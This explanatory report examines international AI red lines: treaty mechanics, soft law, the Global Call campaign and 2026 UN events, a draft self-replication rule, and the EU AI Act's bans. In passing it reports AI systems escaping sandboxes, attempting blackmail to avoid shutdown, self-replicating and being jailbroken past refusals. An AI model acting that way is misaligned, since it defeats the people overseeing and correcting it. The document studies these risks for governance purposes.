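# International red lines for AI and step-by-step regulatory cooperation

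## What a red line is and how states bind themselves

A red line for artificial intelligence (AI) is a limit that states or firms commit never to cross, whatever the benefit. Proposals range from a ban on social scoring, in which an authority ranks people by their behaviour, to a ban on AI that helps anyone make a weapon of mass destruction. Because AI models and their effects cross borders, advocates of such limits usually want them in international law. Governments can try to negotiate a binding ban directly, or they can start with less demanding commitments, such as shared ethical principles, in the hope that common rules will follow.

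One question is whether states can agree to prohibit certain AI systems, uses or lines of development, including those that threaten democracy and human rights. Another is whether lighter cooperation leads to harmonisation, meaning that different countries end up with legal rules that are the same or equivalent in effect. The answers depend on each other. The Global Call for AI Red Lines, a campaign that began in September 2025, asks governments for an international agreement by the end of 2026, which leaves almost no time for principles to become law. Anyone who thinks that demand unrealistic has to show that slower, lighter cooperation will produce harmonised rules before the harm occurs.

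People use the term "red line" to mean different things. Global Partners Digital (2026), a digital-rights organisation, applies it where harm is inherent in a system's purpose, so that no safeguard would be enough. This definition fits social scoring well but fits weapons poorly, because a general-purpose chatbot may be able to help make weapons even though that is not its purpose. The World Economic Forum (2025) includes how AI systems behave as well as how people use them, and its examples include unauthorised self-replication and breaking into computers.

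### Three kinds of ban

A use ban prohibits applying AI in a certain way. A capability ban prohibits building or releasing a system able to do a certain thing. A development ban prohibits an activity that produces AI, such as training a model with more than a set amount of computation. The differences become clearer when one tries to write each ban for the same worry, that AI could help someone make a biological weapon.

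A use ban forbids using an AI system for help with the weapon. It binds the user, and perhaps the firm that offers the system to customers, but the model itself stays legal. Evidence of a breach comes from people's conversations with the system, their purchases and their laboratory work. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) points out that authorities can enforce a use ban only after misconduct has occurred. That is normal in policing fraud, but it is probably too late for an engineered epidemic. The use ban also adds little because making such a weapon is already a crime in many countries, with or without AI.

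A capability ban shifts the burden to the developer by forbidding the release of a model that can give real help. A regulator can check for a breach by testing the model before anyone has done harm, but it is hard to define what a model "can" do. *AI governance through global red lines can help prevent unacceptable risks*, a civil-society essay on an AI policy site of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), proposes that a system must by design refuse every request for help with biological weapons, even from a user who tries to trick it. But a model that refuses may still hold the knowledge, and "jailbreaks", prompts that get round a model's refusals, can bring it out. The essay concedes that developers of current language models probably cannot prove that their systems will stay within such a line, and calls for them to redesign the systems until they can. Taken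 literally, this requirement would keep many current models off the market.

A development ban forbids training runs above a threshold, on the theory that smaller runs will not produce a model dangerous enough to matter, so it need not mention biology. *The Closing Window* (2026) describes such a regime, with the threshold set in training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Operators move every large cluster of AI chips into monitored data centres, and authorities track chip production so that new chips go nowhere else. The obligations fall on chip makers and data-centre owners, and behind them the state. In the draft treaty *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), each party promises both to refrain from the forbidden development and to prevent it within its jurisdiction. Evidence of a breach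 is physical, such as chips and buildings, and a firm can breach the ban without doing any work in biology. Conversely, someone could misuse an existing model without breaking a development ban. *The Closing Window* would let existing models run, on the judgement that they are not catastrophically dangerous. If dangerous ones appeared, it would add a use ban, with checks for prohibited work, including work on biological weapons.

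Most national prohibitions on AI concern uses rather than capabilities. Schwab and colleagues read the AI rules of twenty jurisdictions that host no developer of frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models of the day, and found 127 prohibitions, counting guidance and pending bills as well as law. Ninety prohibit a use, 24 prohibit a capability, and 13 prohibit a harmful outcome however it comes about. About half of the use bans are in binding law, compared with a fifth of the capability bans. Only one of the 127 concerns chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The study excluded military and national-security rules, as well as the United States and China, so the true number of such bans may be higher, but negotiators would find very few domestic models for a red line on biological weapons.

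### How a treaty comes to bind

A treaty is the strongest instrument available to states. The United Nations' *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969) defines a treaty as a written agreement between states under international law, whatever it is called. A treaty on AI would therefore primarily bind governments, and each would have to bind its own companies through domestic law.

Negotiation ends with adoption, which fixes the text but does not bind any state to it. By default, every state that took part in drafting the text must agree to adopt it. At an international conference, two thirds of the states present and voting are enough, unless the same majority chooses a different procedure. Some forums instead decide by consensus, so any participating state can block a decision by objecting.

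The next step is signature. The United Nations' *Treaty Handbook* explains that a state signing in the usual way takes on no positive duties under the treaty. It must only refrain from acts that would defeat the treaty's object and purpose, and it can end that duty by making clear that it will not join. A state normally consents to be bound by ratifying the treaty, which means depositing a formal document with the treaty's custodian, often the UN Secretary-General. A vote in the national parliament does not replace that deposit. There is generally no deadline for ratification, so a state can remain a signatory for decades without becoming a party. A state that never signed can usually still join by accession, which has the same legal effect as ratification.

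Even then the treaty may not be in force. According to the United Nations' *Treaty Reference Guide*, multilateral treaties commonly enter into force only after a fixed number of states consent, and some also require consent from a particular category of states. The Vienna Convention mostly recorded existing practice, yet it opened for signature in May 1969 and did not enter into force until January 1980. There is little reason to expect a treaty that asks governments to give up something they want to take effect sooner, and a delay of more than ten years is very long relative to the pace of AI development.

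Once the treaty is in force, parties must perform it in good faith and cannot use their domestic law as an excuse for failing to do so. A state can limit its obligations when it joins by making a reservation, a statement that excludes or changes the effect of certain provisions for that state. States may make reservations unless the treaty forbids them or they are incompatible with its object and purpose. Allowing reservations can bring in reluctant states that would otherwise stay out, but a reservation to a prohibition could let a state do some of what the treaty is meant to ban. A treaty can forbid reservations altogether, as the International Criminal Court's statute does, though some states may then decide not to join.

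The other device is withdrawal. A party may leave on the terms the treaty sets, or at any time if all the other parties consent. If the treaty is silent, a party may withdraw only if the parties meant to allow it or the nature of the treaty implies a right to do so, and it must give at least twelve months' notice. So under a treaty with an ordinary exit clause, a red line binds each party only as long as that party wants to stay, even if the line's supporters call it non-negotiable.

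### Soft law and framework conventions

Soft law consists of written commitments that are not legally binding, such as principles, declarations and codes. The OECD AI Principles are an example. Whether a document is binding depends on whether the states intended to create legal obligations, not on its title. The United Nations guide contrasts the 1992 Rio Declaration, which expresses aspirations, with the 1984 Joint Declaration of Britain and China on Hong Kong, which is a treaty. *The Concept of Legalization* (2000), a study of how far states turn their commitments into law, cites a US State Department manual for the point that very general undertakings with no criteria for performance frequently reflect an intent not to be bound.

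Governments can agree on soft law quickly, without waiting for ratifications, and revise it as they learn. They can also sign it without giving up much sovereignty. Soft law sometimes becomes binding later. The Universal Declaration of Human Rights was a non-binding text when it was adopted in 1948, but parts of it later gained legal force through customary law, the body of rules that states come to accept as binding through practice. This is a hopeful precedent for the gradual route, though one success does not show how often non-binding texts become binding.

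Labelling law hard or soft also hides differences of degree. *The Concept of Legalization* separates obligation (whether states are legally bound), precision (how exactly the rule defines the conduct) and delegation (whether third parties have authority to interpret and apply it). A binding treaty can be so vague that almost any conduct satisfies it, and a voluntary code can be precise.

A framework convention is a treaty that sets general duties and leaves detailed rules to national law or to later protocols, which are further treaties attached to the convention. The standard example is the 1985 Vienna Convention on the ozone layer and its 1987 Montreal Protocol. States can join while the science or the politics is still unsettled, and the convention gives them a permanent forum for negotiating the rest. But a protocol binds only the states that accept it, so a government can take credit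 for joining the convention and then decline every protocol that imposes strict obligations. Drafters sometimes guard against this. For example, a state joining the 1980 convention on certain conventional weapons must accept at least two of its protocols. The civil-society essay on the OECD site suggests a framework convention as one possible form for an agreement on AI red lines.

### Degrees of regulatory alignment

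The OECD's *Why does international regulatory co-operation matter and what is it?* describes a continuum of co-operation, from exchanging information at one end to harmonising rules at the other, with many arrangements in between.

AI regulators do not yet share a vocabulary for some of the gravest risks, although a shared vocabulary is among the weakest forms of regulatory alignment. Schwab and colleagues found four quite different treatments of loss of control, the danger that people can no longer correct or shut down an AI system, and no two share a threshold or a trigger. Ethics documents in the United Arab Emirates rule out AI that autonomously hurts or deceives people. New South Wales provides for real-time kill switches and limits on self-replication. India's guidelines call for human approval of critical autonomous actions, and the European Union's code of practice includes a commitment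 by developers not to proceed.

Compatible standards go a step further. A standard here is a document in which a recognised body sets out rules or characteristics for a product, and compliance is voluntary. Two countries can keep different laws and still refer to the same standard for how to test a model, for example, so a company doesn't have to do the engineering twice. Under mutual recognition, each country keeps its own rules but accepts the other's tests or approvals. *The contribution of mutual recognition to international regulatory co-operation* (Correia de Brito, Kauffmann and Pelkmans) treats it as one of 11 mechanisms that the OECD has identified. Mutual recognition can save a lot of money; the OECD puts the gain from its own scheme for accepting chemical-safety data across borders at more than €309 million a year.

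Mutual recognition works where both countries have roughly the same goal. It cannot uphold a prohibition, because if one country licenses a model that another forbids, recognising the licence would let the forbidden model in. The red line itself therefore requires harmonisation, meaning that the parties' rules are equivalent in effect. This is the most demanding form of cooperation for a government, which may have to accept a rule quite different from the one it would have chosen and give up some sovereignty.

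It is also unclear whether countries move along the range in that direction. The OECD's *International Regulatory Co-operation* found a shift away from complete harmonisation and towards more flexible options such as mutual recognition agreements. The OECD presents the mechanisms as complementary, which does not imply that countries adopt them in sequence. In AI, Schwab and colleagues found that sixteen of their twenty jurisdictions had provisions in at least three of four areas of governance (risk assessment, evaluation, prohibitions, incident reporting), yet only 22 percent of the provisions were in binding law. Governments have begun to regulate the same subjects, but only the record of particular agreements can show whether they go on to adopt the same obligations.

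### Four tests for an agreement

Four questions help to assess whether a red line works in practice: whether negotiators have defined it precisely, whether the states that matter have joined, whether anyone can detect a breach, and whether a breach has consequences. An expert workshop in February 2026, which Schwab and colleagues cite, produced a similar list of requirements for enforceable red lines: agreed thresholds, verification infrastructure, and a diplomatic coalition. Consequences are a separate question from detection because a violation that everyone can see may still go unpunished.

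Red lines are hard to define precisely. The essay on the OECD site recommends marking out what is definitely acceptable and what is definitely unacceptable, then narrowing the grey area between them. According to the essay, this will probably be easier for self-replication, which involves identifiable actions, than for "power-seeking", where a system gathering resources for a harmless task may look much like one gathering them for a bad one. However, one participant told the interviewers for *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) that "the more concrete your red line, the more decoupled it becomes" from the risk behind it. For example, inspectors can calculate whether a system crosses a compute threshold, but the amount of compute doesn't measure danger. None of the 127 prohibitions that Schwab and colleagues collected defines a capability threshold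 at which it takes effect.

Which states need to join a treaty depends on what it bans. A country that outlaws social scoring protects its own residents even if its neighbours don't, so a treaty on social scoring does some good even with few members. But a single state with enough chips can defeat a ban on developing dangerous models by staying out, and under the Vienna Convention a treaty creates no obligations for a state that has not consented. Most of the leading models come from the United States and China, so a treaty ratified by a hundred other states would still not cover most frontier development. Negotiators can make entry into force conditional on particular states joining, but that gives each of those states a veto.

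Detection depends on verification, the means by which parties check that others are keeping an agreement. Existing national rules provide little basis for it. In the collection by Schwab and colleagues, 56 percent of the prohibitions do not specify who would detect a breach, and more than half of the rest rely on the regulated party to monitor itself. Absolute bans, which have the strictest wording, are the least likely to name a detection mechanism, and 27 of the 39 name none.

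The default remedy in treaty law suits prohibitions poorly. After a material breach of a multilateral treaty, the other parties may unanimously suspend or terminate it, and a specially affected party may suspend it between itself and the offender. If the breach radically changes the position of every party, any party other than the offender may suspend its own obligations. Suspending a trade agreement penalizes the offender by taking away something it values, but suspending a ban on dangerous AI mostly allows the other parties to build it too. Negotiators who want to penalize a breach have to write some other loss into the agreement, such as loss of access to chips or markets.

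## The campaign for AI red lines at the United Nations

In March 2024, AI researchers from China and the West met in Beijing as part of the International Dialogues on AI Safety and signed a statement that set out five red lines. One was that no AI system should be able to copy or improve itself without explicit human approval. The others covered power-seeking, help with weapons of mass destruction, serious cyberattacks, and deceiving developers or regulators about any of these behaviors. All five limit what AI systems do or can do, and none limits how governments may use them.

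The demand reached the UN eighteen months later, when Maria Ressa, a journalist and Nobel Peace Prize laureate, announced the Global Call for AI Red Lines on 22 September 2025 at the high-level meeting for the organisation's 80th anniversary. The campaign's launch press release, *Former Heads of State, Nobel Laureates, and Thought Leaders Urge International Agreement* (2025), lists the French Center for AI Safety (CeSIA), The Future Society, and the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley as organisers. More than 200 people and 70 organisations had signed, among them ten Nobel laureates, nine former heads of state or ministers, and staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. The Global Call now lists more than 300 people and 90 organisations, including OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and the Chinese developer Z.ai. The group is unusually broad, but only individuals and organisations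 can sign, and the heads of state on the list have left office.

The signatories urge governments to agree on red lines by the end of 2026 and to make them operational, "with robust enforcement mechanisms". The organisers' own, more modest plan is for 2026 to end with either a General Assembly resolution that welcomes a set of red lines and invites negotiations, or a joint statement in which ministers of willing states launch negotiations on a binding treaty. Either text would only start negotiations, so governments could meet the plan's deadline and still miss the published one by years.

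The organisers propose enforcing the red lines through a treaty that sets the same prohibitions everywhere. National regulators would license and audit advanced systems and punish violations. An independent technical body would check both companies and countries. It would be modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites.

### Ten examples and six domains

The Call contains no list of red lines. The campaign's website gives ten examples but says that endorsing particular lines is not the campaign's focus, because scientists and diplomats will have to define them together. Six of the examples concern uses of AI: nuclear command, autonomous weapons, mass surveillance, impersonating humans, harm to children, and large-scale persuasion. The other four concern the systems themselves: cyberattack agents, help with weapons of mass destruction, self-replication,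 and systems that nobody can switch off immediately.

Leaving the list of red lines open made the Call easier to sign. Someone who wants a ban on autonomous weapons and someone who worries only about self-replicating models can both support "red lines" without agreeing on any specific one. The signatures are therefore weak evidence of support for any particular prohibition.

The organisers then held six workshops in five countries within six months, and they report that the same six risk domains came up in every workshop. The table matches each domain with the closest example on the website.

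| Domain | Nearest example from the campaign | Kind of ban |
|---|---|---|
| Mass manipulation | Systems that persuade better than human experts, used to manipulate large populations at once | Use |
| Children's safety | Generating sexual abuse material, or hidden manipulation of minors | Use |
| Autonomous weapons | Weapons that kill without meaningful human control and clear accountability | Use |
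| Loss of control | Systems able to replicate or significantly improve themselves without human authorisation | Capability |
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear uplift (help for someone making such weapons) | Systems that facilitate the development of weapons of mass destruction | Capability |
| Offensive cyber capabilities | Uncontrolled release of agents able to disrupt critical infrastructure | Capability |

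The organisers probably overstate the case when they write that the six domains "surfaced independently", since one campaign convened all the workshops and had published examples corresponding to all six. They name attendees representing the European Union, the United Kingdom, Brazil, India, Singapore, Japan, Canada, Denmark and UNESCO, the UN's agency for education, science and culture. They also mention researchers from American frontier AI companies, but no officials from the US or Chinese governments.

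Mass surveillance was left out of the six when participants discussed what they all found unacceptable. Yet according to the website, all 193 members of UNESCO have adopted this line, which also covers social scoring. They did so in a recommendation, which is not legally binding. The campaign gives no reason for the omission. One plausible explanation is that governments carry out surveillance themselves. A ban on helping terrorists make a virus would restrict a government very little, whereas a ban on mass surveillance would take a tool away from the police and intelligence services of the states that have to agree to it.

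Mass manipulation is the only one of the campaign's six domains that bears directly on elections and public debate, and the campaign's example covers only persuasion beyond the level of human experts. A government could respect all six red lines and still use AI to identify everyone who attends a protest, which is a serious gap in a programme meant to protect democratic rights. Protection against such surveillance would have to come from national or regional bans, such as the European Union's, or from a separate agreement.

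Human-rights organisations approach red lines differently. Global Partners Digital's *Drawing the Line* (2026) calls for prohibitions on AI systems and uses that pose unacceptable risks to human rights. The Global Network Initiative's *Governing AI Together* summarises a consultation, held with the UN human rights office, whose participants wanted governments to prohibit or place a moratorium on AI that is fundamentally incompatible with human rights and dignity. They also wanted affected communities to help decide where to draw the lines. Surveillance fits easily within this approach, but biological weapons and self-replication are much less central to it. Because both camps ask for "red lines", a diplomat can agree to the phrase without choosing between them.

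### The Global Dialogue in Geneva

The campaigners hoped that the UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance would consult scientists, companies and civil society, and end its first session with a document setting out clear and verifiable red lines. The General Assembly had created the Dialogue in resolution 79/325, as Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* recounts, and UN Secretary-General António Guterres launched it three days after the Call. CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs' Summary finally published* reports that delegations from 163 countries and more than 60 ministers attended the first session in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026.

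The co-chairs, the UN ambassadors of El Salvador and Estonia, did not include red lines among the four areas of "emerging convergence" they identified. *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, a page from the UN's digital technology office (ODET), lists the four. The first is that AI holds great promise for development if countries weigh its risks. The second is that gaps in computing power, data and skills decide who benefits, so poorer countries need investment. The third is that human rights, especially the protection of children, must be considered throughout the life of an AI system. The fourth is that nobody can govern AI alone. The third comes closest to a red line, but it only calls for human rights to be considered and does not prohibit anything.

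Governments' priorities help to explain this. The organisers collected more than 1,500 written submissions before the session, and according to the ITU, the UN's telecommunications agency, governments were the only group that put capacity-building first. Many states seem to have gone to Geneva mainly to get access to the technology, and a list of prohibited systems does little to help them get it.

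The Dialogue also received the first report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, whose forty experts serve in a personal capacity. The Panel provides evidence, and governments decide what to prohibit. *From AI to 'killer robots'*, published by the UN information centre UNRIC, reports the Panel's warning that AI could do catastrophic harm, with or without a malicious person behind it. The campaigners want the Panel to produce a brief on which red lines are technically clear and verifiable. This would probably help negotiators more than another warning, because almost nobody disputes that catastrophic harm would be bad, but they disagree about what to measure.

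In his opening speech, published as *Secretary-General, at First Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence, Stresses Safety, Human Rights*, Guterres named four priorities: safety, red lines, capacity and transparency. On safety, he asked for common baselines for frontier systems, common methods of verifying risks, and a pledge by companies to test any system that children can reach. On capacity, he promised proposals for a global fund to pay for skills, data and computing power. On transparency, he said AI companies should disclose their use of carbon, water and land.

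Guterres's red lines were about human rights. He said AI must not strip people of dignity or entrench discrimination, and that in high-stakes decisions in justice, healthcare and policing "machines can inform, but humans must decide". These red lines would ban certain uses of AI, and they overlap very little with the six domains. He dealt with frontier systems under safety, where he asked for standards rather than prohibitions. He did call for a legal ban on autonomous weapons, but the Dialogue covers only civilian AI, and states negotiate on weapons elsewhere.

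Volker Türk, the UN High Commissioner for Human Rights, came closer to the campaign's position. On 7 September 2026 he told the Human Rights Council that advanced AI could threaten humanity's existence, and asked the countries that develop AI or belong to its supply chains to agree on international red lines. A limit on frontier AI would not hold without those countries. Arete News' *U.N. rights chief pushes AI 'red lines'* (2026) reports that he also wanted independent verification and common safety limits.

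Türk also suggested a threshold, saying that AI that escapes its testing environment, or blackmails developers to avoid being turned off, "is AI that is too powerful". *UN rights chief calls for international red lines on AI* (Stanciuc, 2026) points out that both have already happened in some form. In July OpenAI confirmed that one of its models had broken out of a sandbox, a closed test environment, and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Several laboratories have published evaluations in which models attempted something like blackmail.

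### What governments did in autumn 2026

On 22 September 2026, exactly a year after the Call, leaders and ministers of 21 countries, together with the European Commission, published a statement on the control of frontier AI. It was the nearest thing to a government reply to the Call. The signatories included the leaders of Germany, Canada, Australia, Spain and Singapore. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* that the signatories asked for mandatory testing before release, outside experts with enough access to judge the risks, and shared reports of serious incidents. They also asked UN members to consider a new international body that would set standards, verify compliance and convene states when AI capabilities cross agreed thresholds.

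The statement goes further than the co-chairs did in Geneva, and the proposed body resembles the one the campaigners want. But it meets neither of the campaign's deadlines. It prohibits nothing. If a developer crossed a threshold, states would meet and might or might not stop it. The statement also does not launch treaty negotiations, since states are only to "consider" the new body. The United States, China, the United Kingdom, France, Japan and India did not sign.

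On the same day, President Trump told the General Assembly that his government "totally rejects" any "globalist scheme" for controlling AI, according to Global Times' *World leaders call for stronger AI safeguards at UN General Assembly* (2026). The campaign's website lists Vice President JD Vance among the leaders who have voiced support for binding international guardrails, but Trump's speech makes it hard to treat Vance's remarks as American policy.

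In late November the Assembly's Second Committee, which handles economic and development questions, approved a Russian draft resolution on AI governance. EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026), citing the UN, reports 79 votes to 57 with 47 abstentions. *Russia Challenges Western Grip on AI with UN Initiative* (2026), from the Russian state outlet Sputnik, reports 42 abstentions. The draft affirms the UN's role in discussions of non-military AI for development and addresses support for the Scientific Panel and the Dialogue. Neither article mentions a prohibition.

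The objections had little to do with AI risk. The United States said the draft favoured particular technologies. Ireland, speaking for the European Union, said the draft tried to influence a separate UN process before substantive discussions there had begun, and Canada called its own objections mainly procedural. By contrast, Cuba argued that developing countries needed a meaningful part in writing the rules. The full Assembly was due to take up the draft in December. Even if the Assembly adopts it, the text will be soft law and will not meet the Call's demands.

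No state has a veto in the General Assembly, so a large majority could in principle endorse a list of red lines over American objections. The Assembly has done something similar for autonomous weapons, one of the six domains. In *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*, the campaign group Stop Killer Robots counts 163 supporters, more than twice as many as the Russian draft had. But that resolution followed years of talks on a fairly well-defined subject. Nobody appears to have put a general list of AI red lines to a vote.

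By early December 2026, no government text seems to have met the Call's deadline, and the UN's own plans now extend beyond it. On 23 November, at a summit on AI safety in Barbados, Guterres asked member states to develop a multilateral framework for AI risks within a year, with independent oversight, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). The second Global Dialogue takes place in New York in May 2027. *A Defining Moment for the United Nations and the Future of AI* (Hickok, Rotenberg and colleagues, 2026) notes that Guterres is stepping down after a decade, so he will not be in office to press for either. The British prime minister, Andy Burnham, has said he wants to broker a global agreement during the United Kingdom's coming presidency of the G20, which could also produce a text, but after the Call's deadline.

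### Writing one red line as a rule

If governments wanted to adopt a red line, self-replication would be a good one to try because it is one of the easier ones to define. The campaign's wording would prohibit developing or deploying systems "capable of replicating or significantly improving themselves without explicit human authorization". A regulator could not apply that wording as it stands. The following draft illustrates what would have to be added. It leaves out self-improvement, which needs its own rule because a model that helps write its successor's training code might already be improving itself.

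1. **Threshold.** A model crosses the line if it can start a working copy of itself on a computer that its operator did not assign to it, without a person approving the step, and the copy keeps running after the operator shuts down the original.
2. **Test.** Before the developer releases the model or connects it to the internet, an independent evaluator switches off its refusals and instructs it to copy itself. The evaluator does this 3,000 times in a sealed network with imitation cloud services and payment accounts. One success is enough to cross the line.
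3. **Duty.** The developer must not release or connect a model that crosses the line. It must secure the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) and report the result within 72 hours to its national authority, which informs the other parties.
4. **Consequence.** A developer that breaks this duty loses its licence to operate advanced models, and all parties bar its products from their markets. If a government fails to enforce the rule, the other parties stop selling it advanced AI chips.

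Several of these choices are contestable. The draft bans a capability, since it tests whether a model can replicate when told to. An evaluator could instead give the model ordinary work and check whether it copies itself unprompted. Far fewer models would fail that test, but the rule would miss the danger that a user tells a model to replicate.

The phrase "explicit human authorization" is also difficult to interpret. The method from *AI governance through global red lines can help prevent unacceptable risks* starts with the clear cases. An engineer who tells a model to back up its own weights on a company server has clearly authorised the copy. A system that rents a server with stolen money and starts a copy there has clearly crossed the line. A coding agent that launches twenty copies of itself on its operator's machines to finish a job faster falls in between. The draft allows this because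 the operator assigned the machines, but the same agent would violate it by renting extra capacity under a general instruction to get the job done. A better rule would define authorization, for instance as written permission from a named person that states how many copies may run, where and for how long.

The evaluator also has to decide whether to give the model its own weights, which it needs to copy itself and which commercial developers guard. If the weights stay protected, the test measures the company's security as much as the model's ability. More models will fail if they are given their weights, but the result will still hold if the weights are stolen. Only this second version makes sense for a model whose weights anyone can download.

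The number of trials also limits what a test can show. If a model fails in all of *n* independent trials, the evaluator can be 95 percent confident only that its true success rate is below about 3/*n*. So 300 clean trials rule out a rate above 1 percent, and 3,000 rule out a rate above 0.1 percent. But if 10,000 people instruct the released model to copy itself, a rate of 0.1 percent would still mean about ten escaped copies. The calculation also assumes that the trials resemble what users will do. Because of jailbreaks, the essay on the OECD site rejects this kind of statistical assurance and asks developers to show that a system is safe against essentially any input, which trials like these cannot do.

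The test is risky because an evaluator who tells a model to escape and copy itself needs a sealed network, and recent experience suggests that even expert evaluators do not always have one. Schwab and colleagues note that in July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute and two frontier developers published accounts of AI agents that acted against real systems and people during capability tests. The institute alone recorded nineteen such events in ten evaluation runs.

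### Too vague, or too late

Drafting can make a red line less vague, and the campaigners can fairly reply that every safety rule began as a general worry. They would also put the burden of proof on developers, so that regulators would not have to prove that a model is dangerous. This works reasonably well for self-replication. It works less well for power-seeking, where the essay on the OECD site tentatively suggests prohibiting actions that leave a system substantially more able to achieve its goals later, which might rule out an agent buying its user a faster server. Mass manipulation looks harder still, since an evaluator would have to compare a model's persuasiveness with that of human experts and then distinguish manipulation from effective election campaigning.

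The objection about timing is harder to answer. The campaign's organisers justify their deadline with forecasts, published by Google DeepMind in 2024, that AI able to replicate and spread across the internet could arrive as early as late 2025, with a median estimate of 2027. With that deadline about to pass, the same forecasts suggest that a treaty would enter into force after the capability exists. Prohibiting something that nobody has built yet is relatively easy. Once companies sell models that cross the line, governments have to take products away from paying customers, and they cannot recall models whose weights are public.

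At the launch, CeSIA director Charbel-Raphaël Segerie said the goal was to prevent irreversible harm and "not to react after a major incident occurs" (HOLO, *Global Call for AI Red Lines to End Big Tech Impunity*, 2025). The essay on the OECD site compares AI to nuclear power, where regulators set the required level of safety even if the operator does not yet know how to meet it. This is a good argument for writing the limits early, but it depends on a regulator with power over the builder, and no international body has that power over frontier AI developers.

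Schwab and colleagues cite a gloomier Chatham House study, which holds that meaningful global coordination is blocked while private firms keep the data on what their models can do and rival powers refuse binding commitments, and that it will become feasible only after a cross-border AI crisis. If so, the campaign is asking governments for an agreement they are not ready to give. The events of autumn 2026 fit that view, though a single autumn is weak evidence. Schwab and colleagues argue that countries can close gaps in their own rules before they agree internationally on which capabilities to prohibit. Most of the draft above could be national law, since a single country could require the test, impose the duty and revoke the licence. It would need other governments only for the sanctions abroad.

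## The European Union's banned AI practices

A government can write a red line into its own law without waiting for a treaty, and the European Union has done this for its 27 member states. Article 5 of its AI Act, adopted in 2024, bans certain AI practices. According to *Prohibited AI Practices* (2025), the original proposal had four bans: subliminal manipulation, exploitation of vulnerable groups, some social scoring, and some live biometric identification by police. Digital-rights groups such as EDRi and Access Now pressed for stronger protection, and the final Act contained eight bans. A ninth took effect on 2 December 2026.

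The table puts the nine practices listed on the European Commission's *AI Act* page into plain words. The first eight bans have applied since 2 February 2025.

| Banned practice | What stays legal |
|---|---|
| Manipulating or deceiving people in ways that cause significant harm | Ordinary persuasion and advertising |
| Exploiting people's age, disability or poverty in ways that cause significant harm | Targeting these groups without such harm |
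| Social scoring that leads to unjustified or unrelated penalties | Scoring for a specific lawful purpose, such as credit |
| Predicting that someone will commit a crime from profiling or personality alone | Support for a human assessment that already rests on facts about a crime |
| Building face-recognition databases by indiscriminate scraping of the internet or CCTV | Targeted collection of images |
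| Recognising emotions at work or in education | Medical and safety uses |
| Deducing race, politics, religion or sexual orientation from biometric data | Labelling lawfully acquired datasets |
| Live remote biometric identification by police in public places | Three kinds of search, with authorisation |
| Generating intimate images of real people without consent, or child sexual abuse material | General image generators with adequate safeguards |

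The list has little in common with the six domains of the Global Call. It touches on manipulation and children's safety but contains nothing on biological weapons, cyberattacks or self-replication. The Act instead requires providers of the largest general-purpose models to assess and reduce those risks. Schwab and colleagues also found eight Article 5 provisions on surveillance that fit none of the six domains. They call these provisions the largest body of binding AI prohibition law in their sample.

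### Fines and enforcers

A company that breaks one of the bans risks a fine of up to €35 million or 7 percent of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher (Jarovsky, 2026, *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*). For small and medium-sized companies, the cap is whichever figure is lower. A company with an annual turnover of €2 million that offers an app for undressing people in photographs would therefore face a fine of at most €140,000, which may not be much of a deterrent. Each member state also decides how far regulators may fine public bodies, which is a significant gap because several of the bans mainly restrict the police.

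National market surveillance authorities, which enforce product rules, handle most of the enforcement. But the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the digital omnibus, gave the Commission's AI Office sole authority over many systems built on a general-purpose model from the same provider, and over AI within very large online platforms and search engines. The AI Office can enter business premises, copy records and question staff. It can also charge a company that defies it up to 5 percent of average daily turnover for each day of delay. A national authority that suspects a company under the AI Office's authority of breaking the rules can ask the office to act, and the office must answer within four months.

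The bans differ slightly across the 27 member states. According to *Prohibited practices*, an overview by the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur, the bans on police use of biometric identification, biometric categorisation and individual crime prediction are based on the EU's data-protection powers, while the rest of Article 5 is based on its internal-market powers. Ireland and Denmark have opt-outs from parts of EU police cooperation, so the police bans do not fully bind them.

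### Live face recognition by police

Remote biometric identification means recognising people at a distance, usually by comparing their faces with a database, without their participation. Article 5 forbids police from doing this in real time in publicly accessible places. The ban covers only use, so companies may still sell the technology.

There are three exceptions. Police may use the technology to search for missing people and for victims of abduction, trafficking or sexual exploitation. They may also use it to prevent a terrorist attack or a "specific, substantial and imminent threat" to someone's life or physical safety (quoted in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 5*). The third exception lets them look for a suspect in a listed serious crime that carries a maximum sentence of at least four years.

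Before police can scan the cameras at a railway station for an abducted child, their country must have passed a law allowing such searches, because the AI Act does not itself authorise them. The police must also assess the effect on fundamental rights and register the system in an EU database. A judge or an independent authority then decides whether the search is necessary and proportionate, and limits how long it lasts, where it takes place and whom it targets. In an emergency, the police can start at once and request authorisation within 24 hours, but if authorisation is refused, they must stop and delete the data. They must report each use to the market surveillance and data-protection authorities. Nobody may take a decision that has adverse legal effects for a person based solely on a match from the system.

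EDRi and other campaigners wanted a ban without exceptions. The European Parliament voted for one in 2023, then accepted the exceptions in negotiations with national governments. The critics' basic objection is that the system must scan everyone's face to find one person. If 100,000 people pass through a station in a day and the system wrongly matches one in a thousand, police get about 100 false alarms while looking for one person. The cameras, software and watchlists must also be in place beforehand, and a police force that has paid for them has a reason to keep finding uses for them. The four-year threshold is less strict than it sounds, because it refers to the maximum sentence, not the one a suspect is likely to receive.

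The words "real time" leave a larger gap, because the Act treats a system as high-risk, not banned, if police use it to search recorded footage later. The Act will require authorisation for targeted searches of this kind, but the omnibus postponed the rules for such systems from August 2026 to December 2027. Public authorities whose systems are already in place by then can have until August 2030. Data-protection law and national law apply in the meantime. The Act also exempts AI used exclusively for national security, an area that includes some of the most intrusive surveillance.

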